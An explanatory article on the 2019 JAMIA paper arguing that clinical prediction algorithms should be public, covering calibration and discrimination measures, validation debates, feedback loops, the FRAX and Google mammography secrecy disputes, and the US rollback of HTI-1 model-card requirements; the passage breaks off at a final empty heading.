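# "Predictive analytics in health care: how can we know it works?", the 2019 paper by Van Calster, Wynants, Timmerman, Steyerberg and Collins

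## The paper and the ideas it relies on

*Predictive analytics in health care: how can we know it works?*, by Ben Van Calster, Laure Wynants, Dirk Timmerman, Ewout Steyerberg and Gary Collins, is about the growing number of algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and what it takes to trust them. The Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association (JAMIA) published it as a "Perspective", online on 2 August 2019 and in print that December (volume 26, issue 12, pages 1651 to 1654).

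"Predictive analytics in health care: how can we know it works?" presents an argument and no new data. Van Calster and colleagues argue that any algorithm used to make predictions about patients should be public so that outsiders can test it, and that hiding one for commercial gain is unethical. They also say that journals and funders should demand openness, and that clinical guidelines should recommend only public algorithms.

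All five work on these algorithms, which medical researchers usually call prediction models. Van Calster, the first author, works at KU Leuven in Belgium and was also first author of the 2014 paper on ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Timmerman is a gynaecologist in Leuven who works on the same disease. Steyerberg, of Leiden, wrote the textbook *Clinical Prediction Models*, and Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants have since written another. Collins, of Oxford, the last author, has spent much of his career testing other people's models. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, by Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, explains how to do this. The five therefore have a stake in whether models are made available, because people who test other groups' models need access to them.

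### From a patient's data to a risk

A predictive algorithm is a formula or program that turns a patient's data into an estimated risk, either of having a disease now (diagnosis) or of some later outcome (prognosis). Here is an invented one for the risk of a heart attack:

L = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.7 (if the patient smokes)

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

A 60-year-old smoker has an L of −2.3 and a risk of 9%, while a non-smoker of the same age has an L of −3 and a risk of 5%. L is the logarithm of the odds, and the second line converts it into a probability. Developers get the three numbers in the first line by fitting the formula to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know.

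Anyone who has those three numbers can run the algorithm on other patients. A machine-learning model may contain millions of such numbers and have no formula that fits on a page, so for these models Van Calster and colleagues ask for working software. A proprietary algorithm is one whose owner publishes neither the formula nor the software.

### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

An algorithm can work in one sense but not in another. Discrimination is how well it ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

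Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of patients who have the outcome. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have it. A model with a good AUC can still be poorly calibrated.

Suppose an algorithm gives 500 patients a risk of 30% and another 500 a risk of 10%, in effect predicting 200 cases. If 75 people in the first group and 25 in the second have the outcome, there are only 100 cases, so the algorithm has overestimated risk twofold. Its AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.64. Halving the predictions to 15% and 5% makes them match the outcome rate in each group exactly, but the AUC is still 0.64 because the ranking of the patients hasn't changed.

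The algorithm's overestimation matters when doctors compare a patient's risk with a threshold or tell the patient the number, as they often do. For example, if a clinic treats patients whose risk is 10% or higher, and the algorithm estimates 14% for a patient whose true risk is 7%, that patient gets a treatment they should not have had under the clinic's own rule. The error does not matter if a clinic has 50 places on a programme and gives them to the 50 patients with the highest scores.

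Treating patients whose risk is 10% or higher means accepting up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. This makes sense if treating someone who has the disease does nine times as much good as treating someone without it does harm. Among 100 patients with a true risk of 7%, treatment would benefit 7 and harm 93. If each benefit counts as 9 and each harm as 1, treating all 100 does 63 units of good and 93 of harm.

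*Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper published in December 2019, compares two British formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Collins and the statistician Douglas Altman had tested both on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 against 0.771), but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the then traditional treatment threshold of 20%, using QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and using Framingham would select 206.

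### Measuring calibration

The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio, or O:E ratio:

O:E = number of patients with the outcome / sum of all predicted risks

For the 1,000 patients in the example, it is 100/200, or 0.5. A value below 1 means the algorithm overestimates risk, and a value above 1 means it underestimates risk.

Two further measures, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope, come from a small regression. The tester converts each predicted risk p back into log-odds, L = ln(p / (1 − p)), and fits two equations to the patients' actual outcomes:

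log-odds of the outcome = α + L  (α is the calibration intercept)

log-odds of the outcome = α + β × L  (β is the calibration slope)

The calibration intercept should be 0. If every patient has a predicted risk of 20% but only 10% have the outcome, the intercept is −0.81, because adding −0.81 to each patient's log-odds lowers the predicted risk from 20% to 10%. A negative intercept means that the predicted risks are too high on average.

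The slope describes the spread of the predictions and should be 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and α at 0 in the second equation, 75% of the patients with a predicted risk of 90% would have the outcome, as would 25% of those with a predicted risk of 10%.

Even perfect values for both can hide errors that cancel out, so Van Calster and colleagues prefer a curve that plots the share of patients who had the outcome against predicted risk. For a precise curve, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without. A stricter standard, which they call strong calibration but regard as utopian, requires the prediction to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics.

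### Why calibration fails in a new place

Internal validation can make an algorithm look good because it tests the algorithm on the population that supplied the development data. The average predicted risk will therefore always be close to the actual rate. External validation is a harder test because it uses patients from a place or period not used to build the algorithm. Measuring discrimination and calibration in these patients helps show whether the algorithm's performance holds up elsewhere.

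Predicted risks often do not match what happens to patients, and in the companion paper Van Calster and colleagues trace this poor calibration to two kinds of cause. The first is differences between patient populations. A university hospital may see more people with the disease than a regional one, so an algorithm developed at the first can overestimate risk at the second. Populations and their treatment also change over time. For example, European clinics began transferring fewer embryos per IVF (in vitro fertilisation) treatment and freezing more of them, which can make an algorithm that predicts the chance of a birth inaccurate. The second kind of cause is how researchers built the algorithm. If it is too complex for the amount of data, it fits noise as well as signal (overfitting), and in new patients it overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. Measurements can also differ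 systematically between sites, for instance because laboratories use different assay kits.

Inaccurate predictions can cause harm beyond over- or undertreatment. For example, a couple given an inflated estimate of their chance of having a child through IVF may go through a stressful treatment on false hope. "Predictive analytics in health care" also says that when the dataset is small, it can be reasonable not to develop a model at all.

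One case in the paper shows how hard it is to predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk in a new setting. Researchers had built a model for obstructive coronary artery disease on 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 European and American centres, where 31% had the disease. Another team later tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, where 44% had the disease. The model overestimated risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, although the higher prevalence alone would suggest underestimation. Its predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63, and the AUC was 0.69. Re-estimating the model's coefficients on the Innsbruck data improved the calibration.

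Researchers call adjusting an algorithm to a new setting or to changed conditions "updating", and they call variation in its performance between settings or periods "performance heterogeneity". The JAMIA article lists the chance to study heterogeneity and to update the algorithm among the benefits of making an algorithm public.

### Which measures to report

In December 2024, Van Calster, Wynants, Timmerman, Steyerberg, Collins and nine others posted a preprint that reviews 32 performance measures, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. *The Lancet Digital Health* published it a year later as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

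They require two things of a measure. It should be "proper", meaning that a model with wrong probabilities does not, on average, score better than one with the right probabilities. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of mistakes. Seventeen of the 32 measures meet both requirements. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, meets neither.

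Their running example is the ADNEX model, which they test on 894 women with ovarian tumours, 434 of them malignant. The AUC was 0.911, but the O:E ratio was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. Recalibrating the model by correcting its intercept and slope brought the ratio to 1.00 and left the AUC at 0.911. At the 10% threshold commonly recommended for more extensive surgery, accuracy (the share of women whom the model classified correctly) fell from 79% to 69%, even though the predicted probabilities had improved.

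The explanation is that accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, while a threshold of 10% treats the missed cancer as nine times worse. Net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues favour for judging decisions, builds that weighting in. With N patients and a threshold t, it is

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

For the original ADNEX, this gives 414/894 − (164/894) × 1/9, or 0.443. On this view, a model is worth using if it beats both treating everyone and treating no one, and ADNEX did. Recalibration increased the figure only to 0.444, because the corrected model caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms, which nearly cancelled the gain. So a sizeable miscalibration made almost no difference at this threshold, which tempers the 2019 paper's warnings a little. How much harm poor calibration does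 depends on the decision, and finding out takes a calculation like this one.

The same counts give the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. Of the 578 women ADNEX put above the threshold, 414 (72%) had cancer. This figure depends heavily on how common the disease is. If 5% of the women had cancer instead of 49%, and the model flagged the same share of women with cancer and the same share of women without it, only about 12% of its alerts would be correct.

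The guidance recommends that researchers always report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. It sets no minimum AUC because no AUC can establish that a model is useful.

### Whether patients are better off

Net benefit is a calculation that assumes doctors act on the threshold, but they may ignore an algorithm or already know what it predicts. An impact study examines whether using the algorithm changes decisions or improves patients' outcomes, for example by comparing wards that have it with wards that do not.

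Good predictions cannot replace such a study. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that algorithms with strong discrimination or calibration after deployment can still harm patients through self-fulfilling predictions. For example, an algorithm may give a group of patients a poor chance of surviving even with treatment, so doctors stop treating them. If the treatment would have helped, more of these patients die, and the new data seem to confirm the algorithm's predictions.

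In the abstract of the JAMIA article, Van Calster and colleagues say that a public algorithm allows independent external validation, assessment of heterogeneity, and updating. They mention neither calibration nor impact studies. External validation includes calibration, because a sound validation measures it. Impact is harder to include, because an outside team can check the predictions with the algorithm and a set of patient records, but learning whether the predictions help anyone requires a study in working clinics.

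## Why the authors want algorithms open to outside testing

Van Calster and colleagues base their case for public algorithms on how much performance varies between hospitals and over the years. Someone has to detect this variation and correct for it, and both require access to the algorithm.

### How much performance varies

To show that performance varies between places, Van Calster et al. cite *Modern modeling techniques had limited external validity in predicting mortality* (van der Ploeg, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2016), which compared techniques for predicting death from traumatic brain injury and tested the models across several studies. Logistic regression and random forests (which combine many decision trees) performed most consistently, but the interquartile range of their AUCs, which covers the middle half of the results, was still 0.07 to 0.10 wide.

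Performance also changes over time. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, another study that the JAMIA authors cite, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built models on 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. The AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model, from logistic regression to neural networks, increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an O:E ratio of 0.81. Davis and colleagues advise hospitals to update a model when its calibration drifts quickly, not only on a fixed yearly or twice-yearly schedule.

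Three of the five JAMIA authors, including Van Calster and Steyerberg, returned to the subject with Maarten van Smeden in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023). The paper discusses the kidney models and a starker case, EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. The EuroSCORE data covered 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, at the start of the period, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6%, when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and the actual rate was 2.8%. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while fewer of them died. The AUC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would have missed the problem.

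An algorithm's predictions can depend on things that have little to do with the patient's body. One neural network trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays reached an AUC of 0.78 on test images from the same sites. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on characteristics such as age and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched on the scanner and on how urgently the doctor had ordered the image, it fell to 0.52, almost chance. A hospital with different scanners and ordering habits could not assume that the network would reach 0.78 there.

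### What outsiders need

To test a regression model, outsiders need the full equation, including the intercept (the −6 in the heart attack formula above). With only the weights for age and smoking, they could rank patients and calculate an AUC, but they could not calculate anyone's risk. They therefore could not check calibration, which is where models usually fail.

Van Calster and colleagues call working software "a must" for "black box" machine-learning methods. The software also has to run on other people's computers. De Hond and colleagues (2022) reviewed guidance on medical prediction models in *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* and found advice to report the software packages and versions and, where possible, to publish the code with the computing environment it needs.

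An online calculator helps uptake because a doctor can enter a patient's details and read off the risk without programming. Van Calster and colleagues welcome calculators and apps that come with sufficient information. But testing an algorithm on 5,000 patients through a web form means filling in the form 5,000 times, and the calculator does not show the numbers needed to revise the model. Even this limited access is often missing. Fewer than half of the published studies in orthopaedic surgery offered either a web calculator or a formula, according to the review *Machine learning prediction models in orthopedic surgery*.

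Moons, Altman and colleagues (2009), in *Prognosis and prognostic research*, advise researchers to consider modifying a model that does badly in new patients before they develop another. For example, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues adapted a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery for use at their hospital in Utrecht, and they give both the original and adapted equations in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (2018). The original developers had studied only patients who stayed overnight, but the hospital also treated outpatients. Kappen and colleagues reduced most of the weights by about a fifth, halved the weight for inhaled anaesthetics, counted more kinds of surgery as risky and added a term for outpatients.

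The original equation predicts a 77% risk for a 40-year-old woman who does not smoke, has been sick after surgery before, and is having a low-risk operation under an inhaled anaesthetic. The updated equation predicts 68% if she stays in hospital and 40% if she goes home the same day. Across the hospital's patients, the update raised the calibration slope from 0.57 to 1.00 and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.68.

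Van Calster and colleagues overstate the case when they write that hiding an algorithm leaves "no possibility to assess whether algorithms work as advertised". A hospital that has bought a proprietary algorithm can compare its predicted risks with patients' outcomes. It can also correct the intercept and slope, because that regression needs only the predicted risks and the outcomes, and it could even add a term for outpatients. But the hospital cannot inspect the algorithm to see why it fails, and may not know when the owner has changed it. Testing therefore requires access to the algorithm's predictions, but does not strictly require that the algorithm be public. The better argument for making it public is that a customer's test covers only that customer's patients, and hospitals deciding whether to buy need results from elsewhere.

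### External validation or local validation

A model that performs well in one place may perform badly in another. The 2023 paper describes a model for the risk of dying in hospital with COVID-19, tested in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUC was 0.77 and the pooled O:E ratio was 0.65. But the 95% prediction interval, the range to expect in a new group of patients, ran from 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and from 0.23 to 1.89 for the O:E ratio. In a new hospital, there might be less than a quarter as many deaths as the model predicted, or nearly twice as many. A team that tested the model only in a place where it happened to perform well could have published a reassuring result.

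Van Calster and colleagues argue that no model is ever truly validated. They call a single external validation a "snapshot" and question journals' demands that every paper on a new model include one, partly because researchers may pick a setting where the result looks good. They want fewer new models and larger validation studies of the promising ones across many places, to measure how much performance varies. They also recommend testing a model locally before a hospital starts using it and monitoring it afterwards.

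In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) want to replace external validation altogether and suggest that it "may not even be necessary". Many models use what they call operational inputs, data about how a hospital delivers care as well as about the patient's biology. They would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, because patients and care differ so much between these cities.

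Their alternative, "recurring local validation", borrows from how technology companies maintain machine-learning systems. A hospital first tests the model on its own past records. It then runs the model in "silent mode", recording the predictions and comparing them with what happens to patients, and uses the data to adjust the model. Once the model is in use, the hospital repeats the tests and adjusts the model again when needed. A hospital without past records can start with silent mode.

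The two papers agree on what a hospital should do before and after it adopts a model, but disagree about whether results from other hospitals are worth having. Youssef and colleagues argue that no one has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and that hospitals with similar patients may still have different equipment and routines. This is a good reason to test locally, but a weaker one for giving up tests elsewhere. The 2023 paper cites a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. If 2% of patients have the outcome, finding 100 cases takes 5,000 patients. A small hospital may need years to collect that many, and until then it has to rely on results from other hospitals.

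In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* (2023), de Hond, Shah and colleagues, including Van Calster and Steyerberg, take a position between the two, matching the test to the model's intended use. A hospital that built its own model needs to check that it still works on later patients, while a hospital that imports one needs to test it on its own patients. Moving a model from adults to children, or from hospitals to nursing homes, calls for a test in the new group and perhaps a separate model. Where performance varies widely between places, they suggest adapting a shared model at each site.

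The choice between local validation and comparison across many hospitals matters for the JAMIA article because local validation allows the algorithm to stay secret. A company can install its product, let the hospital test it and adjust it on request, and Youssef and colleagues do not ask it to publish anything. Comparing many hospitals requires many teams to have the same algorithm, which is much easier if it is public. *From bedside to bench* (2026), a review of research on predictive AI in medicine, describes external validation as relatively rare.

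### When a prediction changes the outcome

Both approaches compare predictions with outcomes, which can mislead once doctors act on the predictions. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh raised this problem in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless...* (2019), published in the same issue of JAMIA as the Van Calster article. A model will seem to deteriorate faster when it and the treatment it prompts are better at preventing bad outcomes.

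*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose that it correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk. Because of the alert, doctors treat 80 of them with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the treatment prevents half of the cases it would otherwise have come too late for. More generally, if the true risk without treatment is p, a share f of the patients get treatment because of the alert, and the treatment prevents a share e of cases, then

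observed share with the outcome = p × (1 − f × e)

The observed rate here is 0.4 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.5), or 24%. The O:E ratio is 0.6, so the model seems to overestimate risk even though every prediction was right. If the hospital adjusts the model to predict 24%, and doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating such patients, and 40 in 100 will have the drop in blood pressure.

Routine retraining can therefore do damage. HealthDay, in *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, reported on a simulation in which researchers retrained a model that predicts death in intensive care once, after doctors had begun to act on its predictions. With the model set to catch 90% of deaths, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly did not flag, fell by 9 to 39 percent. Recurring local validation avoids this problem in its silent phase if doctors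 do not see the predictions, but not in its later rounds.

Lenert and colleagues propose including treatments in the model and monitoring its performance closely. In a letter in the same issue, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues agree about the problem but think that adding treatments as further inputs is not enough. Past patients at high risk often did well because doctors treated them, so a model that learns from their records can class similar patients as low risk. A doctor deciding on treatment needs to know the "treatment-naïve" risk, which is the risk if nobody intervenes. Estimating this risk requires methods from causal inference, since the records do not show what would have happened to treated patients without treatment.

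Van Amsterdam and colleagues also find that a drop in discrimination after a model enters use can be a sign that the model is helping. An outside team with the algorithm and the outcomes, but no record of who received which treatment, could not tell such a drop from real deterioration, and making the algorithm public does not provide those records.

### Testing whether patients benefit

The Utrecht nausea model is a good test of whether accurate predictions help, because Kappen and colleagues had already updated it for their own hospital and effective anti-nausea drugs existed. They randomised 79 anaesthesia doctors, who treated over 12,000 patients within two years. About half the doctors saw each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation, and the others worked as usual. Doctors who saw the predictions gave significantly more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less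 nausea and vomiting.

Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether the predictions were too inaccurate, the doctors still gave too few drugs, or the drugs worked less well than expected. In interviews, doctors said that using a probability alone took a lot of mental effort, especially for a decision they usually made by intuition. The researchers then reintroduced the model with a treatment recommendation next to each risk, and compared patients before and after the change. This time doctors' decisions improved and fewer patients were sick.

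The second result is less secure because the study was not randomised. Of the 42 senior doctors involved, 34 had taken part in the trial and received its results, which may have led them to prescribe more. But both prescribing and nausea changed most among patients whose predicted risk warranted it, so Kappen and colleagues think it plausible that the recommendations caused these changes. If they are right, whether the equation helps patients can depend on whether the screen shows a recommendation beside the predicted risk, and no external validation would detect that effect.

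Van Calster and colleagues prefer to test a model's impact with a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole hospitals or doctors, instead of individual patients, to use the model or not. A doctor who sees predictions for only some patients gets better at estimating the risk of the others, which makes the model's effect harder to measure. Randomising hospitals reduces this problem more than randomising doctors, because doctors work in teams and learn from each other. The comparison should be with ordinary care, since doctors already judge risk without a model. In Utrecht, doctors who saw no predictions also gave more preventive drugs to patients at higher risk.

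Such trials need many patients, and having few clusters can leave the groups unbalanced. In Utrecht, 38% of patients whose doctors saw predictions were outpatients, compared with 27% in the other group, and outpatients are less likely to be sick. One solution is a stepped-wedge trial, in which all hospitals start without the model and switch to it at different, randomly chosen times, so each hospital also serves as its own comparison.

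There are far too many models to run a trial of each. Kappen and colleagues suggest first combining a model's accuracy with the results of treatment trials to estimate how many patients would do better if doctors followed the model. If the estimate shows no likely benefit, they advise against a trial.

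## The dispute over keeping medical algorithms secret

Van Calster and colleagues call it unethical to hide an algorithm for commercial exploitation. They argue that outsiders cannot assess whether a hidden algorithm works as advertised, or monitor when and how its owner updates it. Their point about updates is stronger, because a customer can still test a hidden algorithm on its own patients. Suppose a hospital buys an algorithm and its O:E ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.8 within a year. The patients may have changed, doctors may have begun to act on the predictions, or the company may have altered the algorithm. If each version were public, the hospital could run last year's version on this year's patients. If that version also gave a ratio of 0.8, the hospital could rule out the company's changes as the cause.

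Another ethical argument is based on what researchers owe the patients whose data went into the algorithm. In a 2022 lecture, *Reporting guidelines for prognosis research*, Collins quotes a statement by medical journal editors that people volunteer for research out of altruism, and that researchers owe them honest reporting in return. The editors were writing about volunteers, whereas many algorithms come from routine hospital records of patients who were not asked. Researchers seem to owe those patients at least as much.

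The JAMIA article calls on journals and funders to demand "maximal transparency" in publications on predictive algorithms, and on guideline writers to recommend only publicly available algorithms. Journals can reject a paper and funders can attach conditions to a grant, but a company that pays for its own research and publishes nothing can ignore both. Guideline writers have more influence over such companies, because a recommendation brings in users. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a 2024 systematic review, found too little public evidence overall, though algorithms described in peer-reviewed papers generally had more of it than those that appeared only in registers of products cleared for sale in the United States or Europe.

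### FRAX, a recommended tool with an unpublished formula

FRAX estimates a person's probability of breaking a hip, or of having any major fracture due to osteoporosis, in the next ten years. A research centre at the University of Sheffield released it in 2008 as a free online calculator. The user enters age, sex, body mass index and seven yes-or-no risk factors, such as smoking and a parent's hip fracture, and can add a bone density measurement. Rates of fracture and death differ between countries, so the developers calibrate FRAX separately for each. The 2020 review *FRAX: re-adjust or re-think* counted 71 models for 66 countries, which together have more than 80% of the world's population. It also reported about 3 million visits to the website a year.

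FRAX's developers did not publish its equations. Collins was among the critics, in a 2012 article with Karl Michaëlsson, *Fracture risk assessment*. Yet he pointed out in a lecture that NICE, which writes guidance for the health service in England, includes both FRAX and a rival called QFracture in its clinical guideline on fracture risk. QFracture's developers have released its source code, so it meets the JAMIA article's demand, while FRAX does not.

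People also came to describe FRAX as a World Health Organization (WHO) tool, which gave it a reputation it had not earned through independent checks. The Sheffield unit was a WHO Collaborating Centre until 2010, but *Clarifying WHO's position on the FRAX® tool for fracture prediction* (Ford, Norris and Hill, 2016) stated on the WHO's behalf that the organisation had not developed, endorsed, evaluated or validated FRAX.

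The algorithm was still not public in 2022, when Allbritton-King and colleagues published *Reverse engineering the FRAX algorithm*. They collected the calculator's results for nearly half a million combinations of inputs for white women with low bone density, and built a formula that approximates them. Age and bone density contributed most to the predicted risk of hip fracture, and body mass index contributed little. Determined outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about a hidden formula if they can query it freely. But this reconstruction covers only one group of patients and could become outdated if the developers change the original.

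FRAX also shows that the article's demand on guidelines is broader than its ethical claim, which is about hiding algorithms for commercial gain. The FRAX website is free to use, but doctors have the same difficulty checking an unpublished formula whether or not someone profits from it.

### The developers' case

In 2020, Google Health defended its decision to keep secret the code of a system that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. That January, McKinney and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system made fewer errors than the radiologists who originally read the images. On American images, the share of women with cancer whom it missed was 9.4 percentage points lower, and the share of women without cancer whom it flagged was 5.7 points lower. On British images, the differences were 2.7 and 1.2 points. The researchers did not release the code, saying that it depended too heavily on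 Google's internal tools and hardware.

In October, Benjamin Haibe-Kains and colleagues published an objection in the same journal, titled *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that other scientists could not reproduce the work without the code and a fuller account of how Google had trained the system, and that this undermined the work's scientific value. McKinney and colleagues responded by publishing more detail about their methods, and pointed out that researchers could apply for access to the British images, their largest source of data. But they withheld the working system, for reasons that apply to most commercial medical algorithms.

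One of their arguments was that medical technology has to be a sustainable business, and they suggested drugs and medical devices as parallels. A company may spend years collecting images, paying specialists to label them and seeking regulatory approval. A competitor that gets the finished algorithm can copy it at almost no cost. If companies can't recover their investment, some useful algorithms will never be developed, and patients lose more from that than from a secret algorithm that works.

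The comparison with drugs is a better argument for protection from competitors than for secrecy. The chemical structure of a new drug is public, and other researchers can run trials of it. The manufacturer can accept this because a patent stops competitors from selling copies. Algorithms have weaker protection, especially in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that carrying out an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, which discusses algorithms in general, adds that companies usually prefer secrecy to patents because machine learning moves so fast. It also mentions the opposing argument, that companies can prosper with open software if they are better and faster than their competitors, but concedes that few companies accept it.

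QFracture is a medical example of a company combining openness with business. ClinRisk, the company behind it, produces both open and closed versions of its risk calculators, and offers to keep them reliable and up to date within doctors' record systems. The example is limited because QFracture's developers worked from existing medical records, which cost far less than collecting and labelling scans for a new imaging system.

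Developers also want control over versions. Once a formula is public, anyone can build it into software incorrectly or keep using it after its developers have replaced it. In 2016, for example, the British medicines regulator warned family doctors that SystmOne, a widely used record system, had been miscalculating some patients' scores on QRISK2, the cardiovascular formula. Such errors are a good reason to maintain an official version and certify the software that runs it, but a weaker reason to hide the formula, because anyone can use a public formula to check the software's results.

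McKinney and colleagues also argued that unrestricted access could put patients, doctors and developers at risk, because the law had not settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm. For example, a clinic might use a mammography system with a type of scanner it had never been tested on, miss a cancer, and blame the developer. This is a serious objection to letting anyone use an algorithm to treat patients, but a weaker objection to letting researchers run it on old records, where the outcomes are already known and no patient's treatment depends on the result.

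Their last argument was about the privacy of the patients in the training data. A model with millions of numbers can retain traces of individual records, and an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's record was used. The three numbers in a simple regression formula reveal next to nothing about anyone, so the argument applies only to large models. Even for those, hiding the numbers does not remove the risk, because some of these attacks need only the model's predictions. Privacy may justify controlled access to large models for named researchers, but it is no reason to keep a formula like FRAX's secret.

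Price and Rai (2021), in the *Iowa Law Review*, explain secrecy mainly through incentives. They say it protects against competitors unusually well in machine learning. They also say it harms science, because machine learning can find counterintuitive patterns that other researchers have to examine closely to tell real discoveries from misleading correlations. The neural network for hip fractures, for example, relied on details such as the scanner.

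Price and Rai propose reducing secrecy with the tools that governments use to encourage innovation, such as patents and public grants. Patents offer exclusivity in return for disclosure. Grants pay for the work in advance, so the developer has less need to recover the cost through secrecy, and the funder can require openness in return. The JAMIA article's demand on funders is easier to defend than its blanket ethical claim, because taxpayers have a strong case for seeing an algorithm they have already paid for. The blanket claim also covers companies that paid for their own algorithms, and they can fairly ask what will replace the income they lose by publishing.

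### Disclosing facts about an algorithm

Some people would let companies keep an algorithm secret but require them to describe it. *Priorities for successful use of artificial intelligence by public health organizations*, a 2022 review, says that transparency need not include source code or data, which may be proprietary, but that developers should at least explain how they built and validated the model and what choices they made along the way.

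Collins's lecture goes further. Besides putting a model in a public repository, he lists two ways to make it available without publishing it in full: letting researchers obtain predictions for their own datasets, and showing them the code under a non-disclosure agreement. Access to predictions is enough to measure the AUC and calibration, and it protects the company from copying. But if the company chooses who may test the algorithm, or can stop them from publishing a bad result, the published tests will make it look better than it is. A non-disclosure agreement lets researchers look for the cause of a failure, but may prevent them from telling anyone else what they found.

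The United States tried disclosure of facts about predictive tools on a large scale. Hospitals there rely on federally certified electronic health record software to take part in Medicare's data-sharing programmes. A rule called HTI-1 added requirements for certified software that offers predictive tools, such as a readmission risk score. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, from January 2025 this software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each tool. These covered who had built and funded it, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. People compared the result to a nutrition label and called it a "model card". Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools.

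HTI-1 did not require anyone to publish an algorithm, and the cards were for users of the software, not the public. It therefore fell well short of what Van Calster and colleagues want. A hospital can learn from a card that a tool was built on adults and has never been tested on children, which may be reason enough not to buy it for a children's ward. But the hospital still won't know how the tool will perform on its own patients, and readers have to take the developer's word for the figures. HTI-1 did, however, reach commercial products that journals, funders and guideline writers could not.

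In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the agency that runs the certification programme, proposed to remove these requirements in a new rule, HTI-5. It released the final version on 26 October 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reported that the agency had scaled back its original plans considerably. The final rule still removes the model card requirement. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), it removes the duties to display source attributes and to manage the risks of predictive tools. Both duties end on 28 December 2026.

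According to Nonalgorithmic, the agency's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues more generally that lighter certification will bring in more developers and give hospitals more choice. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises 7 others, so the figure does not show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make health record software, welcomed several of the changes but did not mention the cards.

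A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the agency had the wrong readers in mind, because the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee software. This is a good reply, since a committee that reads a card once, before the hospital buys the tool, may protect thousands of patients whose doctors never open the card. The agency's argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many predictive tools in health record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

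Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may get it, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and perhaps nobody who knows what to ask for. As an example of what checks on AI can uncover, Nonalgorithmic also cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review. A lawsuit over public records revealed these figures. The example supports recording and publishing an algorithm's results more than it supports model cards, since a description of the AI would not have contained those numbers.

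### What researchers took up

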